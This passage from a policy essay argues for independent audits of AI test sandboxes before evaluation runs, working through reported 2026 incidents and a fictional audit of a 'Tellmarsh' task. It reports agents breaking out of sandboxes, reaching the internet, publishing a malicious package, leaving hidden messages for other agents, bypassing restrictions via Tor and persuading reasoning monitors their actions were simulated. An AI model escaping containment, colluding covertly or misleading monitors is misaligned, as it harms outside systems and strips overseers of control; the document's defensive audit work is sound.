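The premises are well supported. Irregular confirms that the matching company name involved "a few of our customers". It told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case only after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. Irregular then held back its public account until its customers had made their own statements. Public and non-profit testers also share tools. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and CAISI (the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards) adopt open-source parts of its sandboxing toolkit. A flaw in those parts could affect all four organisations,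 although anyone can inspect the code.

One objection is that Irregular was already an outside party. Anthropic uses such partners partly because they "provide independent, third-party assessments of our models", and one of them left the connection open. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation organisations depend on the AI companies while claiming to be independent, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar questions.

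But Irregular had built the environment itself, so it was an outsider only to the models. Its failure is a reason not to rely on a supplier's unchecked claims, which supports the case for an audit. The danger of sharing a supplier also applies to sharing an auditor. If every laboratory hired the same auditor, and that auditor overlooked one kind of route to the internet, all the laboratories would have the same gap and would be wrongly reassured by the auditor's report.

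### Laboratories judging their own tests

1. A laboratory that runs its own tests decides which faults matter and what to tell the public.
2. It can lose time, money or reputation if it finds a serious fault.
3. People judge less reliably when they have a stake in the answer.
4. Therefore, someone without that stake should judge the test environment.

Freedman and Hadfield argue by comparison with other industries. If Boeing found a structural problem during testing, other bodies would share the decision on whether the aircraft could fly. A drug company cannot approve its own trial results, and a public company cannot certify its own accounts. The aircraft and drug comparisons fit the release of a model better than its testing, because they concern whether a product is fit for the public, while a pre-run auditor would inspect the test environment rather than the model. The accounting comparison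 is closer, because a financial auditor also checks an organisation's statements about itself, as a pre-run auditor would check the statement "this environment has no internet access".

It is unclear how much conflicts of interest contributed to the incidents. A laboratory has good reason to want to know about a leak in its sandbox, since its own servers may be the next target, as OpenAI's were. AISI's tests also went wrong, though it sells no models. The companies also published embarrassing findings that they "could have very easily kept" to themselves, as the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). A conflict of interest is more likely to matter when staff must decide whether a warning justifies stopping an important run.

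Even when a company publishes its findings voluntarily, outsiders still depend on the company. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Thorsten Holz objects that nobody outside the laboratories could "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems, although it could not see the test that had caused it. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) describe how little even invited investigators could see. Three researchers had six days, could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been good reasons for these limits, but object that OpenAI itself set them. An auditor working on the same terms before a run would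 have the same problem.

#### What the safety frameworks cover

The outside review of safety frameworks that Freedman and Hadfield propose might not cover test environments at all. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

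The study also covers "containment", which Stelling and colleagues use to mean information security controls that prevent someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. A company could score well on this and still test its models in an environment with an open internet connection, where a model could attack a stranger's website without its own files leaving the company's systems. The scores are therefore weak evidence about test sandboxes. They also measure what companies have committed to on paper, which may differ from what they do.

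#### Do insiders know better?

Employees know their own systems far better than an outsider can. An outsider would need time to learn that a package store that looks like an internal service can also fetch files from the internet. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Secrecy also makes an outsider's job harder, and Mickens understands why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox.

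But familiarity with a system can also lead people to overlook its weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers knew their evaluation process well, yet the company found that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic's first search of its own records also missed the January break-in. OpenAI values outside assessors of its models as a protection "against self-confirmation". An auditor can examine the sandbox in confidence, with limits on what it publishes to protect secrets. A sensible auditor would also ask employees to explain the system, then test whether it works as they described.

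### Better engineering and physical isolation

Stronger technical controls might make outside audits unnecessary, because software can work on every run, which a visiting auditor could not do. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes new network protections and regular automated security testing.

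Someone still has to make sure that the controls are switched on and cover every route. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere, so there are problems for an independent check to find. However, neither engineering nor auditing is likely to be enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, points out in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that a long task can create new risks as it runs, so an assessment made at the start isn't enough.

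Some security experts want a more drastic remedy called an air gap, which means running the model on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other computer systems. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl says developers should "definitely" consider it.

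An air gap would have kept all three operators' models away from outside systems. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into the package store and left one another messages, but without an outside connection they could not have used the store to reach Hugging Face. There would also have been no internet access for Irregular to leave on by mistake or for AISI to grant.

Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and information, and Irregular argues in a post that without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". A model that seems harmless on a sealed network might be dangerous on an open one. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Claims Journal that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular sells realistic simulations, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The size of the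 effect is also uncertain, because the post doesn't measure how much a closed connection lowers a model's score.

A true air gap would also make outside testing harder. Testers normally send their requests to a model running on the developer's computers, and Anthropic's recommended sandbox leaves only that connection open. An air gap would cut it, so testers would have to work at the developer's site or receive a copy of the model, which would create a new risk of theft.

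Some test environments allow limited network access, which makes them more realistic than an air-gapped environment but less protected. CyberBinGym's proxy lets agents download software packages but not search the web. Anthropic keeps internet access off by default. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs it, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. An auditor would have little to inspect in an air-gapped environment beyond the physical connections. With a proxy or a monitored connection, the auditor would also have to test the filtering rules, the monitoring and the staff's ability to stop a run.

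## What would the auditor examine?

A pre-run auditor would have to put together a procedure, because official guidance on containing AI tests is new and incomplete. The international network of government AI institutes finished its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as covering how to choose what to measure, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capability, and run and log tests. Containment is not on that list, and the network has yet to agree on further practices for testing agents. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers that "could later inform formal technical standards".

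Anthropic's August guidance for outside testers has the most detailed published steps. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests in which a model has reduced safeguards or can run code or use credentials and networks.

### What a well-built sandbox looks like

An auditor needs to know what a good sandbox looks like before judging one. UK AISI's toolkit offers three kinds. The simplest runs the agent in ordinary containers, which share the host computer's operating system. The second uses Kubernetes, a container manager, to handle more complex environments and start or stop containers as needed. The third, for high-risk tests, uses virtual machines, which have their own operating systems and so add another barrier between the agent and the host computer.

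Containing a model takes more than virtual machines. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved its training and testing into offline environments with several layers of isolation, then had its strongest models attack them. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

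By default, Anthropic allows the sandbox network connections only to the interface of the model under test. ASD (2026) recommends overlapping layers of security for AI agents in general, and advises organisations to validate outside tools and software dependencies before using them. Both ASD and UK AISI warn operators not to rely on the model's good behaviour to contain it.

The table separates what these organisations have published from what an auditor would have to add, mostly by working backwards from the summer's incidents.

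| Step | Published guidance or practice | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | ASD: work out how agents could misuse tools, permissions and networks | Compare the operator's list with what is running |
| 2. Outbound access | Anthropic: no internet by default, verified before every evaluation | Probe from every machine the model could take over |
| 3. Separation of runs | ASD: strict control of interactions between systems | Leave a marker in one run and look for it in another |
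| 4. Credentials | Anthropic: keep the model's interface keys outside; ASD: short-lived, revocable credentials | Search the machines for forgotten keys |
| 5. Task | Anthropic: solvable, with scope stated as instructions; Irregular: check invented names | Solve the task again after every repair |
| 6. Escape trial | Anthropic: supervised, offline, ideally in a second sandbox | Give the trial as much computing effort as a real run |
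| 7. Monitoring drill | Anthropic: live monitoring that ends the run; ASD: test the emergency shutdown | Plant a violation and time the response |
| 8. Contacts | ASD: plan the response to incidents | Call the contacts outside working hours |
| 9. Report | OpenAI: record the exact set-up of an evaluation | Set an expiry date and list the changes that void the result |

The auditor would follow the general method of ordinary security assessments. The US standards body NIST tells assessors of federal computer systems to examine documents, interview staff and test the controls. The auditor would do all three at most steps, because staff can be mistaken about a network and the documents can contain the same mistake.

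### A fictional task

Suppose a testing firm wants to run a laboratory's unreleased model, with its misuse filters off, on a capture-the-flag task. The target is a fictional haulage company, Tellmarsh Freight, and the flag is in its customer database. The model works from an attacking machine on a simulated network that also contains Tellmarsh's mail server and the database. It can install tools from a package mirror, a local copy of a public software registry.

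The firm plans 400 runs of up to 30 hours each, 20 at a time. It tells the auditor that the model can reach only the simulated network and the mirror.

### Step 1: Models, disabled safeguards and reachable systems

The auditor asks for a list of the models that will run, the safeguards that are off, and every system the machines in the environment can contact. The firm also hands over its network diagrams and set-up files. The auditor compares all this with the machines and network rules actually in use, and asks the engineers what each connection is for.

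The environment passes if the list matches what is running and a named person can justify every connection. UK AISI has adopted a similar rule for internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber ranges but which staff must now justify.

Inventories usually fail because they omit something everyone takes for granted, such as Artifactory's connection to the internet. Staff may also start a model with the wrong settings. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those it introduced after the incidents.

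The testing firm's list describes the mirror as internal, but the cloud provider's records show that it has a second network connection facing the internet. The firm passes this step by correcting the list, but the auditor still has to find out whether a model could use the connection.

### Step 2: Outbound access

The auditor signs in to the attacking machine with the model's account and permissions, because a check from an engineer's computer would show only what that computer can reach.

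From inside the test environment, the auditor tries to contact an outside server that he or she runs, using ordinary web requests, name look-ups, direct numeric addresses and every service on the inventory. The auditor then checks the server's log for anything that got through. The auditor also runs the same probes from a machine known to have internet access, because a broken probe gives the same result as a closed route. The auditor should also request the firewall rules, any list of permitted destinations and the operator's own latest test results.

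The auditor then has to repeat the probes from the machines that the model is supposed to attack. Two of the models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet through such machines, and an auditor who tested only the attacking machine could have missed that route.

A sealed environment passes if nothing reaches the auditor's server from any machine. If the operator allows some access, only the listed destinations should respond, and the auditor should try to get around the list. During AISI's incident, Mythos 5 used Tor to bypass some of GitHub's network restrictions.

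The payment card industry already has a version of this test. Under its security standard, PCI DSS, companies that separate their card-data systems from the rest of their network must have testers attack that separation at least once a year and after any change to it. The testers may be employees if they are independent of the people who run the system. Card companies mainly worry about intruders, but an AI auditor also has to check whether the model can escape its environment.

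At the testing firm, every direct connection to the internet fails. The auditor then requests an obscure package from the mirror, which doesn't hold it and downloads it from the public registry, so the environment fails the audit. The firm disconnects the mirror from the internet and fills it with approved packages. The same request then produces only an error.

### Step 3: Shared services and simultaneous runs

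Separate runs often share a package store, a cache or a login. The auditor asks for a list of these services and what each run may read or change in them. The auditor then starts two runs, each with a simple script in place of the model. The first script leaves a unique marker everywhere it can, including in file and folder names, because OpenAI's agents used folder names for their second message board. The second script searches for the marker. It also looks for signs of what the first run has downloaded, since METR found that OpenAI's agents could notice one another that way.

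The environment passes if no trace of the first run is visible in the second and neither run can change anything that a later run will use. The second requirement matters even when runs don't overlap. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The most likely fault is a shared login with write access. Operators may give runs this access because it is convenient in ordinary software development, where colleagues are supposed to see each other's files.

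Tellmarsh's 20 simultaneous runs share a login for the mirror that allows uploads. The second script finds the marker within seconds. The firm clears the mirror, makes it read-only and hides its download records, although giving every run its own mirror would be the cleanest solution. The auditor repeats the test and finds nothing.

### Step 4: Credentials

The auditor requests a list of every password and access key the environment uses, with the owner, permissions and expiry date of each. The auditor then searches the model's machines for credentials that aren't on the list, which can be in set-up scripts, command histories, program settings and memory. With the owner's permission, the auditor tries each one to see what it gives access to, and asks the operator to revoke one to time how long that takes.

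A sound environment contains only invented credentials that work nowhere outside the exercise. The key to the model's interface stays outside the environment, with the harness. Any other real credential the environment needs should have narrow permissions and expire soon, and the operator should be able to revoke it quickly, as ASD advises.

This step can fail even when the network looks closed. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 reached the internet using credentials it found inside the exercise.

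An auditor would report any staff names and internal project names that an agent could find, as well as passwords. In an experiment published in April, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. UK AISI warns that an agent could include such information in requests to outside services. These details could also reveal to the agent that it is in a test, and it could then behave differently.

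At the testing firm, the auditor finds an old installation script on the attacking machine that contains an engineer's working key to the firm's code store. The model could not have used the key with every outside route closed, but it could have used it through the mirror's original connection. The firm revokes the key, rebuilds the machine without the script and lets the auditor search again.

### Step 5: The task

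#### Is it solvable?

The operator supplies the full prompt, the task files and a working solution. Someone then follows the solution from the attacking machine, with the same tools and network rules as the model, and submits the flag to the scorer. The task passes if the scorer accepts the flag, the target stays available for the longest permitted run, and the model has a working way to give up. A person can check the last two conditions without solving the task, and either check could have exposed a fault behind one of Anthropic's incidents.

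OpenAI considers broken tasks a standard risk to an evaluation's validity. For example, the scoring rules may require something the prompt doesn't mention, or a code repository's history may contain the answer. Leaked answers and similar shortcuts are worth looking for in any hacking test, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Some tasks in ExploitGym have no known solution, and an auditor can't pass a task like that as solvable. The operator could remove the task, or keep it and give the model a clear way to report that it is stuck.

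#### Does the prompt set limits?

The auditor reads the prompt to see which targets, actions and networks it permits. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies but the claim is false. Anthropic thinks its own false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

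ASD (2026) lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that can make agents act unexpectedly. An operator has to deal with both, because clearly telling an agent not to use a connection doesn't close it.

#### Do the invented names belong to anyone?

The auditor looks up the name of each invented company, person, website and software package in domain records, code-hosting sites and public package registries. A name that someone already owns is an obvious problem, but an unowned name can also be dangerous if the model has internet access, because the model can register it. Mythos 5 published a malicious package this way, under a name from its exercise.

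For websites, internet standards permanently reserve a few domain endings, including .test and .example, so that nobody can own an address that uses them. But a model may recognise the ending and conclude that it is in a test. An operator who prefers a realistic name can register the domain, or check it again on the day of the run.

#### The Tellmarsh task

The firm's solution worked when its engineers wrote it but now fails because it needs a tool that nobody included when they disconnected and refilled the mirror. This safety change made the task unsolvable. The firm adds the tool, and the solution works again.

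The firm replaces the prompt's statement that the model has no internet access with an instruction, a list of the machines in scope and permission to stop if the task seems impossible. The name check shows that a real removals company owns the Tellmarsh .com address, so the firm changes it to a .test address and accepts some loss of realism.

### Step 6: A closely supervised escape trial

The steps so far test for faults the auditor can think of, but a capable model may find others. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The partners should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People should watch closely throughout, and the trial should take place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox.

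Strictly speaking, this starts the model before the audit is complete. The second sandbox reduces the problem because the model runs in a sealed copy rather than in the environment that will host the test. An auditor could also begin with a public model and use the unreleased one only if the first finds nothing.

Before the trial, the auditor needs the configuration files, a list of software versions and the results of earlier escape attempts. AISI's ready-made test, SandboxEscapeBench, measures how well agents can break out of containers, but an auditor would still have to test the operator's own configuration.

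The environment passes if the model fails to escape within an agreed amount of effort and the operator has fixed every weakness the model reported. The amount of effort matters because a trial much shorter than the real runs could miss an escape that the model would later find. OpenAI cites an AISI study in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on a cyber range by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. It would be better to give the trial at least the budget of the longest planned run and to repeat it several times.

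An escape trial also misses dangers that come from the operator's deliberate choices. In early July, AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Later that month, its agents misused a connection that was not a misconfiguration, so such a search would not have flagged it as one.

For the Tellmarsh task, the auditor sets up a copy inside an offline virtual machine. The model studies the configuration and reports that the container software is out of date and has a publicly known flaw. It then tries to escape five times, each time with the budget of a full run, and fails. The firm updates the software anyway, and one more attempt also fails. The environment passes, although six failed attempts don't rule out an escape on the four-hundredth run.

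### Step 7: A monitoring drill

The auditor first asks which runs the monitor covers, what rules the monitor has for this task, who receives the alerts and who may stop a run. Then, at a time not disclosed to the staff on duty, a script takes the model's place and does something harmless but forbidden, such as trying to log in to a decoy machine that the prompt marks as off limits. The auditor records when the alert appears, when a person responds and when the run stops.

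#### How fast is fast enough?

An auditor can compare the result with published times, but these measure different things. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That figure leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do.

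eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a separate rule for alerts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. Taken together, the two limits could let an agent continue for more than half an hour after an alert. That may be too long, given that 15 systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour. OpenAI does make an exception for the most dangerous case: as 日本時事新聞 reports, work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

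Anthropic's rule for partners is stricter in that the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise whenever a run goes out of scope. This will sometimes end a legitimate run, but restarting a test is easier than cleaning up an attack.

A reasonable pass condition would limit the total time from the violation to the halt. The operator and auditor should agree on this limit beforehand, based on how much harm an agent could do in that time. The halt must also stop any programs the agent has left running in the background.

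#### Why drills fail

The auditor would check whether the alarm covers the test run. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and testing workload that used tools. An alarm drill in a demonstration environment would not have revealed that gap, so the auditor has to run the drill in the environment where the test will take place.

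Staff may also let a run continue after the alarm goes off, as OpenAI's did on June 27. A surprise drill can show whether the person on duty has the authority and confidence to stop an expensive test.

A drill is less informative about subtle violations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. A script that openly accesses a forbidden machine tests the alarm and the people who respond to it, but not the monitor's ability to detect a model that hides what it is doing.

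The testing firm and the auditor have agreed that a run that goes out of scope must be halted within two minutes. In a surprise drill on a Saturday night, the alert appears after 40 seconds. The engineer on duty sees it quickly but believes only a manager may stop a customer's test, and the manager is asleep. The run ends after 52 minutes. The firm then sets the monitor to pause any run that goes out of scope and gives the engineer authority to end it. In a second surprise drill, the run is paused after 50 seconds.

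### Step 8: Incident contacts

If a model gets out of the test environment, the operator will have to reach people who have never heard of the test. The auditor asks for the names and telephone numbers of the people responsible at the operator, the laboratory and the companies that host the machines. The list should also include who will notify outside victims and who will preserve the records.

The auditor would test the operator's contact numbers by calling them at night and describing an imaginary incident. For example, the auditor might pose as a website owner who knows only the address and time of an attack. The operator passes if someone with authority answers within an agreed time, identifies the run from those details and knows whom to inform next.

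Contact lists fail when they are out of date or cover only the operator's own staff. The summer's incidents suggest that a good list could save days. OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, and discovered three days later that its own agents were responsible.

The testing firm passes. Its duty officer answers in four minutes and finds the right run in another ten.

### Step 9: The report and the decision

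The report should identify exactly which environment the auditor checked. OpenAI's recommendations for evaluation reports cover much of the content, including the model and its settings, the tools, the harness, the safeguards and the budget. An environment report would add the network rules, the software versions, the auditor's tests, the faults and their repairs, and anything the auditor could not check.

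One parallel is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A safety case for a test environment should be easier to make, because much of the argument concerns networks and passwords rather than the workings of a model.

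Anyone with the full report could use it to attack the environment. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure" for evaluations in general, which means being open about purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details. An auditor could similarly publish the conclusion, scope and expiry date, but give the list of weaknesses only to the operator and the laboratory.

#### When the result expires

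No published guidance sets how long an audit result should remain valid. PCI DSS combines a time limit with a retest after any change, which would also suit a test environment, though a year would be far too long. The auditor's report should list the changes that immediately void the result, including a more capable model, a new version of the harness or sandbox software, a different network rule, a new shared service or credential, and more simultaneous runs than the auditor tested.

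Some changes need only a partial audit. If a new package is added to the mirror, the auditor might only need to run the separation test and attempt the solution again. But the operator should not decide alone which changes are minor. The firm in the example would probably have called refilling the mirror minor, and that change broke the task.

#### Should the Tellmarsh test go ahead?

The auditor at first says no to the test because of three faults, each enough to stop it: the mirror's route to the internet, the shared login that let runs exchange files, and the 52 minutes it took to halt a run. The open route also makes the engineer's key and the removals company's address much more dangerous. A model might have got through the mirror and attacked a real business, mistaking it for its target.

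After the repairs, the auditor repeats the affected steps and concludes that the firm can run the test. The conclusion covers 400 runs of this model, at most 20 at a time, and expires after 30 days. Before each batch, the firm must repeat the outbound probes and confirm that the monitor can still pause a run. It must also tell the auditor about any change on the list. The firm and the laboratory make the final decision, and the auditor's report identifies the risks they are accepting.

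### What access would the auditor need?

Most of the work requires ordinary but deep access to computers and people. The auditor needs to read the configuration and logs, sign in with the model's permissions, run harmless programs, and watch the monitor's alerts arrive. Interviewing engineers privately is important because a junior employee may know about a shortcut that isn't in the documents. The auditor also needs a disposable copy of the environment for the escape trial, and permission to test services that belong to other companies, such as the cloud provider.

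This access also creates risks, because thieves may want the auditor's list of unrepaired faults and a careless test could disrupt other work. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence and security think tank, assesses the security risks of different kinds of outside access to frontier AI and sets out controls to reduce them. For an environment audit, sensible controls would include temporary accounts, a record of everything the auditor does, and a requirement to work on the operator's premises.

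#### Can the auditor do without the model's weights?

An environment auditor rarely needs the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned in training. Companies guard the weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's controls.

In the usual test set-up, a harness like Inspect sends only commands into the sandbox, which runs them the same way whether they come from a model, a script or a person. An auditor can therefore test the network, shared services, credentials, task, alarm and contacts without a model.

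The escape trial requires the model, but the auditor only needs to send it instructions and observe what it does, which the ordinary interface allows. If the laboratory doesn't want to give an outsider direct use of a model without misuse filters, its staff can operate the model while the auditor chooses the instructions and watches. The auditor then relies on the laboratory to connect the right model with the right settings, and the report should record this dependence.

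The weights matter more in two situations. One is when monitoring looks inside the model. OpenAI's new system, as Campus Technology describes it, examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. A drill with a script would not test this layer, because a script has no internal activity. The auditor could ask the laboratory to have the real model attempt a harmless violation in the sealed copy, and check whether it triggers an alarm. Finding out why the monitor missed something might require access to the model's internal signals, but the laboratory could provide recordings of these without handing over the weights.

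The weights also matter when they are stored on the same machines as the test, as they might be in an air-gapped environment, because an agent that broke out of its container could try to copy or alter them. The auditor has to test whether the agent's account can reach the place where they are stored, but a dummy file there works as well as the real weights.

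## Which failures would such an audit catch, and which would it miss?

The Tellmarsh audit would have found most of the faults behind the 2026 incidents, but only because its steps come from those incidents. An auditor hired in June would not have known to hide markers in folder names or to probe the internet from the target machines, and so would probably have done worse than the verdicts in the table suggest.

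| Fault | Would an audit have found it? | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: direct internet connection | Yes | One connection test from the container |
| Irregular: internet access through target machines or credentials in the exercise | Probably | Probes from every machine; a trial of every credential |
| Irregular: fictional name that matched a real domain | Yes, if the domain already existed | Domain look-up |
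| OpenAI: unknown flaws in Artifactory | Probably not | Escape trial, with luck |
| OpenAI: runs sharing a store that could reach the internet | Yes, if the auditor may question the design | Inventory and marker test |
| OpenAI: tasks that no model had solved | Yes, but not which ones were impossible | Request for a working solution |
| OpenAI: staff who let a run continue after an alert | Perhaps | Surprise drill |
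| AISI: internet access granted on purpose | Only if the auditor may challenge the design | Reason for each connection |
| AISI: misleading prompts in some runs | Depends on the prompts sampled | Solving the task from the prompt |
| AISI: no live monitoring | Yes | Any drill |

### Open connections and invented names

The direct connection from Irregular's container is the easiest failure for an audit to catch. It was there whether or not a model used it, so a test lasting a few minutes would have found it. A single web request from inside the container would have reached the auditor's server, and the environment would have failed the audit.

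The auditor has to test the right copy of the environment. Irregular writes that its experiments "often use different parameters". If internet access was on in some experiments and off in others, an auditor who tested only one with access off could have wrongly passed them all.

Looking up the fictional company's name would also have worked, provided the real domain already existed, because the records list obscure domains as well as famous ones. Near matches are harder to catch because nobody can check every similar name. In one of Irregular's runs, the model moved on to a different site with a somewhat similar name, where it found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

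An audit can't catch a domain that someone registers after the audit. Repeating the look-up before each run leaves less time for this to happen, but a stranger could still register the name during a 30-hour run. It is safer for the operator to own the names. For a software package, this means publishing a harmless placeholder under the name.

### The flaw in Artifactory

OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that nobody had reported, so checking Artifactory's version number against lists of known flaws would not have caught it. An active search might have. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which frontier models attacked a staging copy of the institute's research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. They found a five-step route to other users' data, which AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed. One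 model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, not counting staff time.

The exercise also produced false alarms. Models that only read the source code reported the most faults rated high or critical, but many were impossible to exploit in practice or were trade-offs AISI had made deliberately. This method was the easiest to set up, but it took the most staff time because only experienced engineers could sort through the reports.

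AISI was mainly looking for mistakes in its own set-up, whereas the flaw in Artifactory was in a commercial product. OpenAI's agents found that flaw, so an escape trial with the same model could in principle have found it too. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that broke out were sharing their discoveries. A trial with five or ten agents working alone could easily have missed it.

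But the auditor wouldn't have needed to find the flaw. The inventory would have shown that agents without misuse filters shared a store that could reach the internet, and the marker test would have shown that they could leave each other messages there. Either finding is a reason to replace the store with an offline mirror, which agents could not have used to reach Hugging Face even after breaking into it. By June, an auditor who looked inside the store might also have seen the agents' notes. But an auditor allowed to check only the containers' own connections would have had to pass the containers.

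### Access granted on purpose

AISI's cyber ranges had the internet access that AISI intended, so they would have passed a conformity check, which compares an environment with its operator's specification. Only an auditor entitled to challenge the specification could have objected to that access.

An auditor would have had good reason to object to the agents' open internet access. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the evaluation used two versions of a cyber range called Doing Life, and an agent could technically solve both without the open internet. In one version the agent started inside the target network, and in the other it first had to break in. UK AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but a package mirror or a filtering proxy might have met much of that need. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

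It is less certain that an auditor would have made the objection in July. UK AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in frontier evaluations, and an auditor who knew the field might have seen nothing unusual in them. AISI could also have overruled the auditor, but it would then have had to decide explicitly whether to accept the risk with its newest models. It admits it was slow to revisit that decision.

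### Broken tasks and ignored alarms

An auditor who asked for working solutions would have learned that no model had solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, but not which of those tasks were impossible. AISI's misleading prompts affected only some runs, so an auditor who tried one or two prompts might have seen only good ones. An auditor could more easily have found that the target at Irregular shut down after 24 hours.

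A drill would have shown immediately that AISI had no system for watching the evaluation live. It is harder to say whether a drill would have predicted OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the run continue, because the same people might have responded perfectly to an obvious violation in a drill.

A monitor can also pass a drill and then miss a real model's misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents, the ones that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A scripted drill contains no such argument, so the auditor should also test the monitor on recordings of real incidents.

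### What trial runs can detect

An auditor can find an open connection by inspecting the machines, but to learn whether a model will go out of bounds, the auditor usually has to run it. If the model does so with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance *P* of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n.

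Anthropic at first counted six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor would need about 70,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run. The Tellmarsh firm, running 20 at a time for 30 hours each, would take 12 years to finish them.

When AISI ran Mythos 5, the model went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%). At that rate, ten trial runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour.

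| Source of the rate | Rate per run | Chance of seeing it in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first count | 0.004% | 0.04% | About 70,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 2.9% | 25% | 104 |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 21% | 90% | 13 |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's replication | About 30% | 97% | 9 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replication | About 80% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

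The last two rows come from a simulated capture-the-flag task that Anthropic built after the incidents, whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. An auditor could similarly break a task on purpose in a sealed copy of the environment and see what the model does. This could make rare behaviour common enough to see in a few runs, but the auditor still wouldn't know how often real tasks are broken. Anthropic is also cautious about its results for the newer models. In its replication of the PyPI incident, those models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

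#### Why the figures are only illustrations

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of going wrong. Anthropic's runs clearly didn't, since four of the six affected ones involved the same model and exercise. If that exercise accounted for, say, 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, 0.4% of its runs would have been affected, and an auditor would need about 750 runs of it for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. An auditor who ran only other exercises might never see it.

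The runs at AISI weren't independent either, because later agents used what an earlier one had left on GitHub. An auditor starting with a clean environment might see less misbehaviour, and ten runs could then have well under a 90% chance of detecting any.

Anthropic's first count also left out the January run. Changing the six to a seven would not correct the rate, because the total number of runs was too low as well.

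#### What a clean trial is worth

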